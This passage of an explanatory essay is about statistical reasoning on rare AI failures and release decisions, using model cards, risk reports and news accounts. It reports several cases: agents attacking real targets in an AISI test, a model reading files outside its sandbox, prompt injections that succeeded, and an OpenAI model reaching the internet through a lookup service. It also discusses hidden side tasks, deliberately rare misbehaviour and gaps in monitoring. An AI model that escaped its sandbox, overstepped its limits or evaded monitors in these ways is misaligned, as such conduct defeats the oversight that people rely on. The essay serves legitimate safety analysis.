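"Under 0.01%" also covers everything from just under 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 million, and readers can't calculate an interval without the number of cases and completions. Anthropic gives counts for another test in the same card, in which attackers hid instructions in material that an agent would read. Fable 5.1 followed them in 4 of 5,471 runs. The attack also worked in 1 of the 1,653 runs where a safeguard had passed the request to an older model. The exact interval for that second rate is 0.0015% to 0.34%, so the two true rates may well differ even though both observed rates are below 0.1%.

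The figure for Mythos Preview applies to earlier versions, so it isn't an estimate for the model that customers received. The later card's summary attributes the workarounds to Mythos 5.1, but its detailed section attributes them to Fable 5.1. The two have the same weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's responses), but Fable 5.1 has extra safeguards, so it may behave differently as a product.

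### Why a monitored rate is usually a lower bound

The rates for Fable 5.1 come from monitoring software that afterwards checks records of Anthropic's internal use of the model. The monitored traffic includes ordinary work and tests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own document of that name, lists how much of each the monitors sampled.

| Internal traffic | Share sampled |
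|---|---|
| Responses with reasoning from common agent software | All |
| Other responses with reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% |
| Actions with significant effects by common coding agents | 25% |
| Other programmatic traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

Claude Opus 4.6 checks the first two kinds of traffic using only the response. Claude Opus 4.8 checks the rest using both the prompt and the response. A further stage removes false alarms and passes about 50 sessions a week to people for review.

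Random sampling does not by itself bias a failure rate, because on average it reduces failures and completions in the same proportion, but it can easily miss rare failures. If 100 failures occur among 10 million completions and a monitor samples 0.2% of the completions, the sample has only about an 18% chance of including a failure.

However, combining different kinds of traffic can bias the estimated rate if the monitor checks a larger share of one kind than another. Suppose agents produce a million completions with ten failures, and the monitor checks them all. Other traffic produces 100 million completions with 10,000 failures, and the monitor checks 0.02% of them, or 20,000 completions with about two failures. Together, the checked completions contain 12 failures in 1.02 million, or 1.2 per 100,000, but the true rate for all the traffic is 9.9 per 100,000. To correct the bias, the developer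 has to weight the failure rate for each kind of traffic by its share of all completions.

Missed failures lower the reported rate even when the monitor checks everything. If the monitor catches 60% of real failures and the later stages keep 80% of those, the reported rate will be 48% of the true one. A reported rate of "under 0.01%" could then mean a true rate of up to about 0.02%. False alarms raise the reported rate, so it is a lower bound only if people have confirmed the cases. A monitor's sensitivity can also vary greatly with its input. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged far fewer of Mythos 5's actions when it was also given the model's reasoning.

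An incident in the Fable 5.1 card shows how a failure can go unnoticed when nobody knows to look for it. An outside partner found that in one of thousands of trials, the model had read files outside its closed test environment. The partner then searched earlier results and found that the previous model, Fable 5, had done the same thing in the same test. Anthropic rates the incident as low severity and acknowledges that outside evaluators, not its own evaluations, caught this and other recent cases.

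Changes in monitoring also make rates hard to compare over time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company expanded its monitoring to most other internal uses of its most advanced agents. A later model's rate could be higher because the monitor now covers riskier work. Anthropic gives a similar warning about Fable 5.1. The model may misstate users' wishes to other agents slightly more often than earlier models did, but changes to its safeguards and instructions might explain the difference.

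### Nineteen actions, ten runs or two models

*Incident Report* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), gives enough detail to calculate several rates from one set of failures. In July 2026, the institute ran seven models on simulated computer networks, for a total of 122 runs. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In ten runs, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

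| What is counted | Result | Share | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs of all models | 10 of 122 | 8.2% | 4.0% to 15% |
| Runs of Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| Runs of GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9% | 0.07% to 15% |
| Runs of the other five models | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
| Models | 2 of 7 | 29% | 3.7% to 71% |

The 8.2% rate for all models depends on how many runs each model had. If Mythos 5 had made up half the runs instead of about a third, the overall rate would probably have been higher, even with no change in any model's behaviour. The 19 actions average 0.16 per run, but they aren't 19 separate pieces of evidence, since one agent that decides to attack a target may take many steps to do it. A rule that discards one-off failures would exclude GPT-5.6 Sol's result if it counted affected runs, since there was only one, but not if it counted actions, since there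 were two.

These intervals assume independent runs, but the runs were connected. AISI found that most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity by a Mythos 5 agent, which left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. If the runs had been independent, GPT-5.6 Sol would have had at most one of the ten affected runs by chance less than 2% of the time. But if one agent's actions led others to misbehave, Mythos 5's nine affected runs amount to fewer than nine independent failures, and both the interval and the comparison between models are less certain than they look.

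The rates also apply only to this test. Some prompts were misconfigured, so agents wrongly believed they couldn't solve the task without going beyond its limits. The institute stopped the evaluation when it discovered the first case, so any runs still under way had less time to develop such behaviour. It says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. The count is still more useful than most incident reports, because the institute reviewed all 122 runs and published how many had no such actions.

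### Which incidents become public?

Published incidents are a selection, so counting them doesn't give a failure rate. Anthropic says that many minor incidents occur in evaluations of any advanced model, and that it aims to report the ones that shed light on the model's behaviour. It left two observations by outside partners out of the Fable 5.1 card because describing them would have required the partners' approval. It considers both less concerning than the incident it described.

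Counts of officially recognised incidents can miss warning signs that staff notice but don't escalate. In a letter to Anthropic, US Representative Greg Casar points to an admission in OpenAI's report on an incident with its own models. An internal team had seen the models communicating without authorisation as early as late May, but nobody escalated it as significant.

Even if developers disclosed everything, they couldn't provide rates for the rarest behaviours. While preparing the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic's staff discussed behaviours so rare that no feasible number of tests could characterise them well. Anthropic regards this as an inherent limit of testing a model by observing what it does.

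After an incident, evaluators can simulate similar circumstances and run the simulation as often as they need. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. These tests have a known number of runs and allow a fair comparison between models without endangering anyone outside the simulation, but the resulting rates apply only to the simulated situation.

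## When should a single failure change a release decision?

A confirmed failure proves that a model can behave harmfully in conditions like those of the test. If the behaviour would be catastrophic, that may be enough to stop a release. If it is minor, the decision depends on how often it happens, and a single failure gives only a very rough estimate of that.

### Whether it can happen, and how often

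Suppose each conversation with a model brings its users a benefit *B*, and each failure does harm worth *H*. The expected harm is smaller than the benefit only if the failure rate is below

$$r^{*} = \frac{B}{H}.$$

The table applies this to one failure in 1,000 conversations, where the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from 1 in 39,500 to 1 in 180. It uses a benefit of one cent per conversation, and all the dollar values are illustrative.

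| Failure | Harm each time | Highest acceptable rate | Expected harm per conversation across the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting a user | $5 | 1 in 500 | 0.013 to 2.8 cents |
| Deleting a company's database | $10 million | 1 in 1 billion | $253 to $56,000 |

The evaluator needs more runs before she can decide about insults, because the acceptable rate falls inside the interval. More runs would hardly affect the decision about database deletions, since even at the bottom of the interval the expected harm is 25,000 times the benefit. With a filter that stopped 99% of deletions, it would still be 250 times the benefit. If the true rate were one in a billion, the chance of seeing a deletion in 1,000 conversations would have been only one in a million.

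This reasoning assumes that the failure is real and that the test prompts resemble ordinary use. If deletions were 1,000 times as common in the test as in customer use, the expected harm would start at 25 cents per conversation. That is still too high, but a test built to provoke failures could exaggerate the rate by much more.

Strictly speaking, a language model can write almost anything, because at temperature 1 nearly every sequence of tokens has some tiny probability. Saying that a model "can do this" is therefore informative only if it means the behaviour is likely enough to appear in a test of practical size.

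A test of 1,000 conversations with no deletions can't show that the expected harm is low enough for release. The 95% upper bound on the deletion rate would still be 0.3%, and at that rate, if each deletion caused a $10 million loss, the expected harm would be $30,000 per conversation. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a billion would take about three billion conversations without a deletion.

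### What engineers learned about proving very low rates

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this requirement would run for ten billion hours on average, or about 1.14 million years, before failing. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would still wait about 114 years on average to see a failure.

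Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement doesn't solve the problem. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first bug was fixed to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required rate, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that testers tend to find the most frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the system less. Between the 40th and the 130th failure of a military-style command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in every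 5,000 years of running.

They also calculated what someone with no prior knowledge should conclude from a clean test. After a period *t*<sub>0</sub> without failures, the probability of getting through a further period *t* is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

If an evaluator starts without strong beliefs about the failure rate, 1,000 clean conversations give an even chance that the next 1,000 will also be clean, and a 0.1% chance that the next million will. She can justify more confidence only if she starts with strong beliefs, and Littlewood and Strigini doubt that a developer's record can support them. If all *n* of a developer's earlier products met the requirement, the same kind of calculation gives a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that the next one will, which is 92% after ten successes.

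Kalra and Paddock (2016) made the best-known calculation of this kind in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to do this. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

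### How far does the comparison hold for language models?

Language models are easier to test than aircraft in one important way, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. With 10,000 copies and ten seconds per conversation, three billion runs would take about 35 days. Butler and Finelli allow a similar exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can process them quickly in a test. If a system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough.

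Judging the results would then be the bottleneck. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in a million would raise 3,000 false alarms across three billion responses. Butler and Finelli warn that checking whether an answer is right often takes longer than producing it. Use also grows as easily as testing does. At its 2025 volume, ChatGPT handled three billion messages in just over a day.

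Language models, like conventional software, can't be tested the way an engineer overloads a bridge to show that it will hold up under normal traffic. Software has no comparable measure of stress, and it fails on particular combinations of inputs. Steering a model towards harm or extrapolating from a less safe version is a rough substitute for overloading it, but nobody has checked these methods at failure rates near one in a billion.

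Language models are harder in two other respects. Attackers look for inputs that cause failures, so the distribution of prompts can change after release. Retraining a model to correct one behaviour may also alter many others, whereas a programmer can often trace a software bug to a few lines of code.

### How many clean runs should follow a fix?

Suppose a developer wants to show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 0.1%. The test plan requires 3,000 runs without a failure, but the model fails at run 2,900 and the developer retrains it. The most lenient choice is to discount the failure, keep the earlier clean runs and do about 100 more. That assumes the retraining fixed the problem and made nothing else worse, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a system.

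Restarting the test at zero after a fix is not always the cautious choice. It discards the earlier clean runs, but it also discards the failure, which is still evidence about the model if the fix did nothing. Littlewood and Wright (1997) showed this in *Some Conservative Stopping Rules for the Operational Testing of Safety-Critical Software* and proposed Bayesian rules to replace restarting. They also found that how cautious such a rule is depends on how the developer words the reliability requirement.

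Under a simple Bayesian rule with a uniform prior, the developer still counts the failure after the fix, as if the fix had changed nothing. With one failure, the developer needs about 4.74/*p* runs in total to show that the failure rate is below a target *p*, compared with 3/*p* with no failures. For a target of 0.1%, that is about 4,740 runs.

| Run at which the model failed | Clean runs needed after restarting | Clean runs needed if the failure still counts |
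|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| 1,740 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 2,900 | 3,000 | 1,840 |

Restarting the count is too lenient after an early failure. If the model failed at run 100 and the fix did nothing, 3,000 more clean runs would bring the total to one failure in 3,100 runs, with an upper bound of 0.15%. After a late failure, carrying the failure forward is the more lenient rule, because it relies on old runs that may no longer describe the retrained model. The 1,840 new runs alone would support an upper bound of only 0.16%. A developer who wants protection against both a useless fix and a harmful one can calculate the number of new runs under each rule and require the larger.

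Restarting the test after each failure also raises the chance of passing by luck. If no fix worked and the true rate stayed at 0.1%, each new test would have a 5% chance of passing, and a developer allowed ten attempts would have a 40% chance of passing at least one. Counting all earlier failures makes a lucky pass harder, because the total number of runs required rises to about 6,300 after two failures and about 7,750 after three.

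### Does the fix reach related failures?

A developer can also train a model on the exact case in which it failed. This makes the harmful output less likely in that context, but how far the change generalises depends on what the model learns. A model that deleted a folder without permission might learn to ask before any destructive action, or only to leave that kind of folder alone. Rerunning the original case would show no failures either way.

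Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes how the company tries to fix problems without compromising the checks that found them. When monitoring or an audit finds a problem, staff build a simple test that recreates it and use that test to compare possible fixes. They train the model on a separate set of examples and keep the original monitoring and audits out of the process, so that these can serve as an independent check.

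For difficult problems, Anthropic says it applies a fix only once it is confident it understands the cause. Its fix for blackmail by agents took several months to develop and used training data very unlike the test that exposed the behaviour. It has deliberately not fixed some other problems, such as models reporting their users' wrongdoing to outsiders, because it hasn't studied their causes well enough.

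Early versions of Mythos Preview took destructive shortcuts and gave themselves permissions they shouldn't have had. Anthropic added training exercises that penalised this behaviour in settings different from those where staff had seen it, so any improvement in the original settings would have to come from the model generalising what it had learned. The exercises also gave no reward for completing the task, because that might have taught the model to take the same shortcuts more discreetly.

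An evaluator can check a fix by writing new situations that share the suspected cause and keeping them out of training. Sixty tests without a failure would put an upper bound of about 5% on the failure rate in such situations. Sixty tests are enough to catch a fix that works only on the original case, but far too few to show that the behaviour has become rare.

### Why did Anthropic judge the risk of Mythos Preview very low?

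In April 2026, Anthropic was offering Mythos Preview to a small group of customers and using it heavily for its own work. The risk report says the model sometimes ignored instructions in order to get round an obstacle, even when this could do damage. It still concludes that this tendency did not significantly raise the risk of the model causing serious harm through actions its users didn't want, and it rates the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

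Anthropic's main reason is that, in these failures, the model was usually open about what it was doing and was still trying to complete the assigned task. Automated monitoring found it lying about such actions or making them harder to notice in fewer than 1 in 500,000 completions. All the severe cases came from earlier versions, before the most effective changes to the model's training, and Anthropic found no sign of a hidden goal behind them.

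It also argues that the model would have struggled to conceal such a goal. In one test, researchers gave the model a secret side task, and it completed the task unnoticed only about 4% of the time in transcripts with long reasoning. They also tested whether models could deliberately take a harmless action at a chosen low rate, a skill that would help a model misbehave too rarely for audits to catch. Some earlier models could do this when the researchers supplied an obvious source of randomness or a method, but in more realistic conditions every model's rate fell to zero.

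Finally, Anthropic expects monitoring to catch enough attempts for staff to find and stop the rest. This is a good argument when the harm takes many attempts. If monitors have a 10% chance of catching each attempt, they have a 90% chance of catching at least one of 22 attempts. But they would miss a single attempt 90% of the time, and Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring after the fact is unsuitable for irreversible actions.

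The report also contains evidence against its own conclusion. In one exercise, researchers trained a model to put flaws into code only after it had used the same memory file across several sessions, and Anthropic's audit missed the behaviour. The company also did not know how risky Mythos Preview was when it first began using the model internally. It is only moderately confident that the model has no unknown dangerous tendencies, and says its standard of rigour would not be good enough for much more capable models.

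### Why did OpenAI pause after one training run?

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI model in training was trying to identify a person from clues in a blog post. It was not supposed to have access to the live internet. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, the model found that the service for looking up internet addresses could still reach the outside world, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. After the chatbot answered a test question by saying that the capital of France is Paris, the model sent 18 more questions.

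These messages did little damage in themselves. But OpenAI's safety case, its argument that the work was safe, had assumed that the model "could not access the live internet", so OpenAI stopped all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It also decided never to resume training that model, even though the training had already penalised the behaviour correctly.

The response to the alert had also failed. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents* reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown didn't work, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before engineers stopped it. Under rules OpenAI had announced in August, staff should pause a run if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert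 is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on October 1 and that OpenAI announced this on October 23. The company had used teams of AI agents to look for other ways out. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had an outside connection. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without internet access and plans to keep doing so until it considers its safeguards adequate.

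The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that, in a separate review earlier in the year, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

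The two companies decided differently partly because they had assumed different things. OpenAI had assumed that something could not happen, which a single counterexample refutes. Anthropic had assumed that Mythos Preview had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions the company was worried about, and argued that the model was unlikely to attempt them and that monitoring would probably catch it if it did. Rare failures were compatible with that argument, so they did not force a change.

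The decisions also had different stakes. Anthropic was assessing a model already in limited use, while OpenAI was interrupting work it could restart within days. Both companies were judging their own models and had a commercial interest in the outcome.

### For and against acting on one event

The strongest reason to act on one event is that investigators may find a larger problem behind it. When OpenAI investigated during the September pause, it found many routes to the internet besides the one its agent had used. A technology executive quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said researchers inside AI companies were worried after the July attack on Hugging Face because the problem seemed older and more widespread than they had thought. Waiting for a second event is also a poor plan when the first could be irreversible.

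OpenAI's pauses were only partly reactions to isolated events. The September incident came two months after the one in July. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the pause announced in August was not about a single incident. The company had seen various degrees of misalignment in its most capable models, which were improving faster than it had expected.

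The main argument against changing a release decision over a single failure is the expense and delay. OpenAI says that its stricter security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it estimates that its new monitoring adds 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. AI companies also see far too many incidents to stop for each one. Tom's Hardware relays a report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, most of which had not caused real-world harm. Some experts quoted there consider the incidents one-off and expect better controls to make future ones less severe. Others doubt that developers can anticipate every way a model might go wrong.

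The greater the possible harm, the weaker the evidence needed to justify pausing a release. If a pause costs *C* and would prevent a loss *L* when the alarm is real, it is worthwhile when the probability that the alarm is real exceeds *C*/*L*. For a $20 million pause and a possible loss of $1 billion, the threshold is 2%. An alarm from the judge discussed earlier, whose flags were real 8% of the time, would therefore justify a pause even though it was probably false. If the possible loss were $100 million, the threshold would be 20% and the same alarm would not justify a pause.

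Someone should read the transcript before such a consequential choice is made. If a reviewer as reliable as the one assumed earlier confirmed the failure, the probability would rise to 82%; if the reviewer rejected it, the probability would fall to about 0.2%. Either result would settle the decision at both thresholds. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is sensible for this reason, because it limits the first response to a short check and, if doubt remains, a pause of the affected run. A company-wide pause can wait for evidence that the same weakness exists elsewhere, as long as the shutdown works.

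A rule that any failure blocks a release would also penalise careful testing. If a model fails once in 100,000 runs, a developer who tests it 1,000 times has a 1% chance of seeing a failure and being blocked, while one who tests it 300,000 times has a 95% chance. A rule for minor failures should therefore set a maximum failure rate and a minimum number of runs. For catastrophic acts, it makes more sense to treat one confirmed failure as grounds to stop the release, and to require a minimum amount of testing so that developers can't pass by testing too little.
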